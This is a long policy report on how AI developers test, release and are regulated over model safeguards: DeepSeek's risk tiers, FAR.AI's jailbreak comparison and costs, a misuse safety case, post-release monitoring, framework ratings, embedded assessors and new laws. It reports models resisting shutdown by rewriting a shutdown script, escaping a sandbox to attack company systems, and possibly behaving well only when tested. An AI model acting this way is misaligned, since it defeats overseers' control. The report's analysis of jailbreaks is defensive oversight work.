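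The main duty of anyone who adapts a model is to test it again. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes may weaken its refusals without noticing, and the original developer's test results no longer apply to the hospital's version. The hospital should also record what it changed, because another clinic may build on its version. A company that runs open models for paying customers can do more, since it controls the copy they use. Like the developer of a hosted model, it can filter requests, monitor accounts and ban people. Banned users can still download the model, but some won't have the equipment to run it.

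### What Chinese developers published in 2026

Many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping used a July speech both to encourage open source and to call for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

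DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company now approves hosted access and downloadable weights separately, so a model may qualify for one and not the other. DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

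| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted ones | An analysis of how close the model is to DeepSeek's "red lines", safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
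| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | A written finding that the remaining risk is safely below the red line, and the committee's approval |

Assessing each danger separately is sensible, because a model with average overall scores may still be the best open model at hacking. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also prefers safeguards that keep working after release, which favours changes to the model over filters around it.

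The tiers have the same weakness as marginal risk. If a rival publishes a very dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could be nearly as dangerous and still count as L1. The policy offers some protection against this, because DeepSeek says it will not release a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, and 程 reports that its assessors must record a model's contribution to cumulative risk as well as its marginal contribution. But the company relies on expert judgement and has set no numerical limits. It also has not promised to publish its full analyses of L3 models, so outsiders may be unable to check the size of the safety margin.

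The committee may also be less independent than its name suggests. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee's seven or more members come from inside the company, including the product team, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek does separate the staff who test a model from those who manage its release.

Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish must go through tests without the filters that protect its hosted service. In a November assessment, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews reports that the model did so in 40% of tests without the service's filters and in 12% with them. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights without adding filters should expect a rate closer to 40%.

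DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). According to the assessment, the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Those are good terms for a paid review. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Concordia AI found improvements in safety but also that users could get around the safeguards.

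Removing the filters is a milder test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes DeepSeek's tests but doesn't mention any attempt to fine-tune the model for harm. A model that refuses dangerous requests even without filters could still become dangerous after a few hours of further training. Unless DeepSeek adds a fine-tuning test, its results will be more informative about careless users than about determined attackers.

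Ma reports that during testing, MiniMax's M4 model found severe, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and combined flaws to escape its sandbox and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax strengthened its defences and restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version. It plans to provide those abilities separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions.

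This resembles the trusted access that OpenAI and Anthropic offer but is harder to maintain with open weights. If MiniMax kept the dangerous abilities out of the public weights, an attacker would have to rebuild them, but if it only trained the public version not to use them, a little fine-tuning might bring them back. The institutions' version needs as much protection as any hosted model, because a single leaked copy would end the restriction for everyone.

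## How to test whether the safeguards are enough

A developer that has chosen its safeguards still has to find out whether they reduce the risk enough for release. A filter that stops 90% of attacks in the company's own test may stop far fewer once thousands of strangers try to beat it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the British government's AI testing body, sets out five steps for safeguards against misuse:

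1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement for the safeguards, which must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. It also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. **List the safeguards.** Some stop a user from getting harmful help, and others keep dangerous people from using the model at all. The list should also include the work that keeps these defences effective, such as fixing newly discovered jailbreaks.
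3. **Collect evidence.** Testers can attack the whole system or one part of it, run fixed sets of harmful requests, or use AI to search for weaknesses. Outsiders should either do some of this testing or assess the developer's results.
4. **Plan to repeat the tests.** The developer decides how it will keep checking the safeguards after release.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes down its reasons, asks outsiders to criticise them and, ideally, publishes a version without the sensitive details.

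The monitoring plan comes before the release decision because a good test result is valid only for a while. Somebody may publish a new jailbreak a week after release, and a company that can't detect it has little reason to think its safeguards will keep working.

The requirement has to be specific enough that a test could show the safeguards don't meet it. A promise that safeguards will be "robust" is too vague for that. The company in the invented example could instead require that the model add no more than 0.1 successful attacks a year, the limit it chose earlier.

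### Choosing the evidence

A fixed list of harmful requests is easy to run, but it mostly shows how a model responds to people who give up after one refusal. When the US audit office GAO tested four chatbots, all four refused at first and later helped the testers plan attacks (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*), so a test that stopped at the first refusal would have passed them all.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a list of harmful requests, so the developer has to test harmless requests too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines results on both kinds of request, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a similar test for biology. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results separately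 for each major way a company offers a model, because the safeguards may differ. For example, OpenAI's monitor for Astra does not cover one of the company's older APIs, and a test through ChatGPT would not reveal that gap.

The Institute wrote its steps for misuse, but they also work for accidents. Suppose the charity with the benefits adviser requires that the chatbot wrongly turn away fewer than 1 in 100 eligible people. If the charity tries 300 realistic cases and finds no such error, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. After 30 cases without an error, it could rule out only rates above about 10%, which isn't enough to show that the chatbot meets the requirement.

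### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Companies usually test their own safeguards in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran the same attacks on four leading hosted models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues combined known jailbreak methods at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

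The full test had 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these fields. To save money, they tried each jailbreak on a few requests first and continued only if it worked on at least half of them.

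| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely to work on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that tests only with random attacks could therefore greatly underestimate what a skilled attacker can do. Newer models were not always safer, since random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

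The results also varied by type of risk. For the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues calculated what a careful attacker would spend to find one reliable jailbreak in each field:

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

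These figures are higher than the averages in the first table because they include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and allow for near-duplicates. The ranking of the fields is uncertain because it depends on the method. Hacking is the most expensive field for Grok 4.5 in this table, but FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists it as the cheapest, at $24, using the simpler average. The large gap between the two weaker models and the two stronger ones remained under all the settings Timm and colleagues tried.

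The biology results suggest that a developer can protect one subject well and leave others exposed. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the newer model did no better overall in the other fields. A single security score would hide this difference. The biology result is also the least certain, because the automated marking missed a third of the true jailbreaks in that field, compared with 23.6% overall. In its announcement, FAR.AI claims that an attack costing $58 extracted harmful information in every field, which is hard to reconcile with the report's biology results.

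### What it means to find no jailbreak

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly resisted attacks that worked easily on their competitors. This is useful evidence that their safeguards work, particularly against amateurs who copy methods from public forums, but it does not rule out universal jailbreaks for either model.

Part of the reason is the size of the sample. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The methods in FAR.AI's collection can form more than 100 million different attacks, so that rate would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

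FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that they deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible. People with more time have broken strong safeguards before. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the AI Security Institute found several attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and on Anthropic's classifiers, then helped the companies fix the weaknesses.

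The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for somebody using FAR.AI's tools and methods, and a different approach might cost less. Even $14,000 would be a small expense for the criminal group in the ransomware scenario, which had up to €1 million.

FAR.AI used its results to propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection should reliably produce practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use in their products, such as checks on requests, answers and the model's internal signals.

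A model that fails the standard has weaknesses that its developer could have prevented with known methods, which is a good reason to withhold it until they are fixed. Passing is much less informative, because the standard covers a limited set of attacks and does not measure how much the model's answers would help anyone. Governments could reasonably require a pass when they buy AI services, as FAR.AI suggests, but it would be a mistake to treat a pass as permission to release the model.

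Companies have since replaced most of the models in the comparison. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt would break the chemical safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's because the tracker also counts breaks that are not universal jailbreaks. Even at 1.4%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

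### From test results to residual risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure how much time an attacker loses to the safeguards. They use this to connect the number of jailbreaks to the number of attacks, which a developer can't infer from the jailbreak count alone. Their example concerns novices with little money who need a hosted model's help over weeks or months.

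Specialists first write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would need. Paid testers then try to get answers, and the developer records how long each answer takes. When testers do something that would have lost them an account, the developer tells them and adds the time needed to get another, which a separate team has estimated. It doesn't ban their accounts because that would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks.

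Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use two a day. With an unprotected model, the work takes 30 days. If getting around the safeguards adds a day and a half for each answer, it takes 120 days, and someone who gives up after 60 days gets only halfway. Safeguards can therefore reduce risk even if they all eventually fail, because many people will stop trying before they succeed.

Clymer and colleagues express the yearly risk as:

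> risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after that much time. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model and the risk with no model. The difference is the harm the model adds despite its safeguards.

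The developer then writes a safety case whose main claim is that the added risk is below a threshold. Three other claims support it:

- The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along the route that the developer tested.
- The added risk will stay below the threshold, because the tests exaggerate the danger and the company will correct any growing problem within a month.
- The safeguards will remain in place for as long as people can use the model.

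The developer needs evidence for each claim. To show that its tests overestimate the danger, for example, it needs testers who are more skilled than the novices, have at least the same resources and earn more when they succeed. The testers should not own shares in the company, because they would then profit from a release that their success might delay.

This structure lets critics find the claim they doubt. The first claim would be false for Astra, which can carry out attacks without a person guiding each step, so a case about novices would cover only part of its risk. The example also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues judged that models in 2025 could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Models now recognise tests more often, so a developer would need new evidence for that assumption.

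Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit for corrections arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check that it was short enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless, and the risk took about three months to exceed the threshold because novices still needed time to do the work. One month would therefore be fast enough in their example, but it would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few answers. They leave that case unsolved.

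They also call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". This is fair, since nobody knows how many people will attempt a rare attack or how long they will persist. The calculation can still show which guesses matter most. If doubling the number of attempts would put the risk over the threshold, the company should not rely on its guess about that number.

### Persistent attackers

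In the invented example, the filter and account monitoring let through 2% of attempts if their mistakes are unrelated. If there are 1,000 attempts a year, and the model raises the chance of success by 2 in 1,000 for each attempt that gets through, it adds 0.04 attacks a year, well below the company's limit of 0.1.

This estimate doesn't account for some people trying much harder than others. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single messages with longer conversations in which the attacker keeps trying. The attacker's success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% with longer conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages, so a company has to test persistent attacks directly rather than multiply its single-message result by a standard factor.

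Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a persistent attacker who gets through half the time, while the other nine still get through 2% of the time. The overall share is then:

> 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 1.8% + 5% = 6.8%

The number of added attacks rises from 0.04 to about 0.14 a year (1,000 × 0.068 × 0.002 = 0.136). Persistent attackers make a tenth of the attempts but account for nearly three-quarters of the added attacks. The total now exceeds the company's limit, even though the safeguards work as well against ordinary attackers as before.

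The calculation also shows where better safeguards would help:

| Case | Share of all attempts that gets through | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets through 2% of the time | 2% | 0.04 |
| One in ten is persistent and gets through half the time | 6.8% | 0.136 |
| The same, but the safeguards stop every ordinary attacker | 5% | 0.1 |
| The same, but persistent attackers get through only one time in five | 3.8% | 0.076 |

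Even a perfect defence against ordinary attackers would only bring the risk down to the limit, with no safety margin. Reducing the persistent attackers' success from 50% to 20% would lower the risk further. The company should look for ways to recognise repeated attempts, such as linking one person's accounts, before it spends more on a filter for obvious requests.

The true figure could be higher still, because the calculation gives everyone the same added chance of success, and persistent people may also be better at carrying out the attack. If the added chance were 4 in 1,000 for persistent attackers, the total would be about 0.24 attacks a year.

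### Release, restrict, strengthen or delay

The company can release the model if the residual risk is below its limit by a reasonable margin, the tests covered the people it worries about, and somebody is ready to respond to new jailbreaks. The model in the example has a residual risk of 0.136, so it fails the first condition. The test results help the company decide between its three other choices.

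Strengthening the safeguards makes sense when the tests reveal a specific weakness that the company knows how to fix. Here, the weakness is that persistent users can get past the safeguards. After the change, the company has to repeat the test with people who know about the new defence and try to beat it. It should also repeat the tests with harmless requests.

Restricting the model is better when only some abilities or users cause the problem. The company could offer the dangerous function only to vetted customers, or release the model without a tool that makes the attack easier. Restrictions also give defenders time to prepare. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits Anthropic's early release to selected companies and agencies with helping defenders find exposed systems. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, protection depended much more on the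 model's safeguards, and officials worried that people could get around them. A successful limited release is therefore weak evidence that a model is ready for the public.

The company should delay release if it cannot fix the weakness soon and a restricted version would still be too dangerous, or if it has not done the tests that matter. It should state what has to change before release, such as a new test result or a finished defence. Otherwise it may wait for months and then release the model with the same weakness because a competitor has released its own.

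A developer that releases downloadable weights has these choices only before publication, and has to base its decision on tests of the model without the filter or monitoring.

### Signs of failure after release

A company should repeat its tests at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months for a severe risk, and whenever something important changes, such as a new version of the model, a new tool or a new group of users. Outside developments should also prompt a test. The AI Security Institute's examples are new software for building AI agents and new ways around safeguards.

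Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers keep attacking the model for as long as it is in use, with access to the same websites and black markets as real attackers. If testers who once needed three weeks to get a set of answers now need two days, the safeguards have weakened, even if nobody has reported an attack. A falling price for jailbreaks on the black market would be a similar warning.

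The company's own records are harder to interpret. A sudden fall in blocked requests might mean attackers have gone elsewhere, or that they have found wording the filter misses. Staff can check by running known attacks through the system and reading a sample of the requests that got through. A rise in blocked requests might come from more attackers or from a faulty update that refuses harmless questions. Complaints from researchers can help distinguish these, as they did when Anthropic blocked too many biology requests.

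Speed matters most when a universal jailbreak becomes public. Suppose the company has reduced its added risk to 0.076 attacks a year, and such a jailbreak raises the rate to 2 a year. Less than five days at that rate would use up the rest of the year's limit of 0.1. The company would have longer if each attack required months of help, as in the simulation. Either way, it should decide before release who may suspend the dangerous function, and practise the suspension.

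Sometimes a safeguard works as intended and the harm continues. For example, Grok might have passed a test of whether it refuses to make nude images while people were using it to put real women in bikinis. The clearest sign of this problem is a series of complaints about outputs that the company's rules allow. The company then has to correct the risk scenario's account of how the harm happens and choose a different safeguard.

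## Who checks the release decision and what the law requires

A developer usually sets its own risk limit, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough to release a model it wants to sell. A drug company cannot do all of that alone. Outsiders checking AI developers' release decisions have mostly had to start from what the companies publish about their own rules.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

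SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, analyses them, addresses them with safeguards and organises its decisions, with each area counting for a quarter of the total score. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if its coverage could hardly be better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

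Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low totals are partly to be expected, since the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Comparing companies with each other is more informative. A framework that combined the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Many of the frameworks list safeguards against misuse without tying them to a particular risk or level of ability:

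| Company | Total score | Score for treating risks | How its misuse safeguards relate to its thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | Detailed for a lower level, only broad aims for the next |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | "Potential" safeguards for High models, without a firm promise |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | Detailed for three levels out of four |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | Measures it "may include" once a model reaches a level |
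| Meta | 21% | 20% | A list with no levels attached |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | A list with no levels attached |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | A list with no levels attached |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | A list with no levels attached |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | A list with no levels attached |

A company that promises "output monitoring" without saying when it applies can release an unmonitored dangerous model without breaking its promise. Measurable standards for these safeguards would also help, but no company scored above 10% for setting them. If a company promised a jailbreak success rate below 1%, for example, anyone could compare that promise with public test results such as Gray Swan's.

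The Future of Life Institute (2025) was somewhat more favorable to OpenAI. It found that the company's thresholds lead to required safeguards but saw no clear link between those thresholds and specific tests.

The SaferAI scores measure what companies write, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A careful company with a short framework would be underrated. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, whereas another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5% because it counted more than frameworks. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati technology company, write the framework that came third.

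Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic earned half marks for its policy on halting development, but in February 2026 it replaced its promise to pause, so it would probably score lower on that criterion now. Meta may now score higher. Its old framework applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* applies to models that would "substantially contribute" to one. The new wording should cover more models, because few models would be the only way to cause a catastrophe.

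### What outside testers can see

None of the 12 frameworks included a commitment by the company not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. This matters because outside evaluators usually test a model under terms the developer sets.

The simplest arrangement is to give outside groups a short period of access before release. OpenAI has let such groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2024, the American and British government institutes tested a version of its o1 model, but they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had measured only some of its abilities, at one moment, in a version that could still change.

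An evaluator with better access to a model is not necessarily freer to publish what it finds. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR rightly disclosed this at the top of the page, but readers still can't tell what the account would have contained without those restrictions. The terms were better for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks of companies' internal use of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

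Testers who can only send requests to a model will miss some weaknesses. They could not have discovered, for example, that OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop a training exercise in September. In a September 2026 paper listed by GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that outside assessors embedded in a company can examine risks that depend on its internal systems and practices.

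After Anthropic pledged to admit such assessors, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would be able to tell. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
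- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. It has six weeks, starting in early December.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can improve them.

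The conditions vary, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce can say if the cuts affect its conclusions.

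Most of those conditions are reasonable for people who will be handling trade secrets. The worrying condition bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were in internal testing, so this restriction hides results about the kind of model that has already caused harm. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report and can act on it, but the public will have to trust that committee.

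Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also let it publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees,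 and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the promise, which seems right. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Even an unpaid assessor depends on the company to invite it back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not agreed on the terms, so Transluce has some reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI while it writes the first report. A legal right of access for assessors would remove much of that pressure. The White House has begun to push in this direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to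 hire outside safety auditors.

### What the law requires before release

A law can require developers to have safeguards that match a model's risks before release, or only to publish what they do. Of the four main laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring matching safeguards.

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Developers that follow the Code of Practice may put a model on the market only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers that don't sign the code must meet the Act's duties in some other way.

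The developer sends its framework and its report on the model to the EU's AI Office but doesn't need approval to release the model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand safeguards after a model is released, or order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use as well as public release. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

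The vague frameworks in SaferAI's ratings are therefore a legal problem too, because a company that makes specific commitments takes on more legal risk than one that stays vague. A company that writes "we will block 99% of these attacks" could break the law by blocking 95%, while one that writes "we may consider filters" can hardly break it. The maximum fine is also small. For a company that earns $500 million a year, the point at which California counts a developer as large, it is 0.2% of annual revenue.

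New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also centres on published frameworks. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could expose a company that ignores its own rules, but it will be less useful if the company's framework is vague.

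| | Must safeguards match the risk before release? | Who checks? | Does it cover open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable | The AI Office and, under the code, usually outside evaluators | Yes, if they pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | No; the developer must publish a framework and follow it | The state, mostly after the fact | Yes, from large developers |
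| New York RAISE Act | No; mainly disclosure and incident reports | The state, mostly after the fact | Yes, from large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | No; mainly disclosure | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Yes, from large developers |

The EU exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The state laws base their main duties on the developer's size, so a large company can't avoid them by publishing a model's weights. A small company that publishes a very capable model may avoid most of these duties.

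The Commission can order a company to withdraw an open-weight model, but none of these laws can bring back copies that people have already downloaded. An adequate rule for open-weight models would require developers to run a worst-case test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, before publishing the weights.

Congress has not passed a comparable national law, but the federal government already influences releases. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval for each advanced model would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the administration also has a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not release it publicly. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework ties safeguards to particular risks or whether it treats every company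 alike.

### The proposals of late 2026

Companies, campaigners and members of Congress all proposed stronger rules in the second half of 2026. The proposals differ mainly in who would decide which safeguards a model needs.

In *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December, Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing before release, but only for models at the "true frontier". The results would help determine whether a model can be released and with which safeguards. Governments would get the power in advance to respond in steps, from requesting information or more safeguards to restricting a developer's access to computing power. Microsoft wants governments to make the important decisions but to build on standards and practices already emerging in the industry.

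In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended adding regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator to what California and New York already require. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

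The speed limits address a danger that testing before release would miss, because a model can help build its successor before any customer uses it. They don't determine which safeguards a model needs against hacking or biology risks, so a company could wait 90 days and still release a model with a weak filter.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American proposal that names no author, addresses that question most directly. It is based on how the US government already sorts nuclear facilities and laboratories by danger. Federal agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would set the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and buildings, to test whether the safeguards match each model's level.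 Companies that knowingly hide serious risks from AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work could be liable for the harm.

A common scale would fix the main fault in the company frameworks, since no developer could list a safeguard without saying when it applies. It would also let outsiders compare companies. But an AI model is harder to place on a scale than a nuclear facility. Inspectors can weigh radioactive material, whereas a model may become more dangerous when somebody gives it a new tool, so the agencies would have to revise the levels often. The proposal also doesn't specify whether examiners could block a release, or what the scale would require of a model that anyone can download.

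According to Hashim and colleagues, three bills in Congress (the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act) would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated and could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act is the strictest on release because a developer would need approval before releasing each advanced model. As of early December, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

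### Objections to the proposals

Critics of the companies' plans accuse the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Two months earlier, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype or capture.

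Others, who want tougher regulation, distrust the companies for the opposite reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and a coalition of campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, made a similar demand. They called for the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits.

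A company's motives don't show whether its proposal is good, so it is more useful to look at whom the proposal would burden. Rules that favour established companies tend to impose large fixed costs on everyone, which big companies can afford and newcomers can't. Testing only the most advanced models would mostly spare newcomers. A 90-day wait would first affect whoever has the strongest model, which in November was arguably Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture therefore looks weak on these points.

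It is stronger when applied to the content of the tests and standards. If governments build on existing industry practice, as Microsoft suggests, they will start from frameworks with a median score of 18%. Companies know the most about their models and should contribute evidence, but someone else needs to decide what is enough.

A required test can also be a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would let models through by being slow. Without a deadline, however, a slow centre could hold up a safe model for months. Because there are only about five leading developers to assess, the institute thinks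 the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors.

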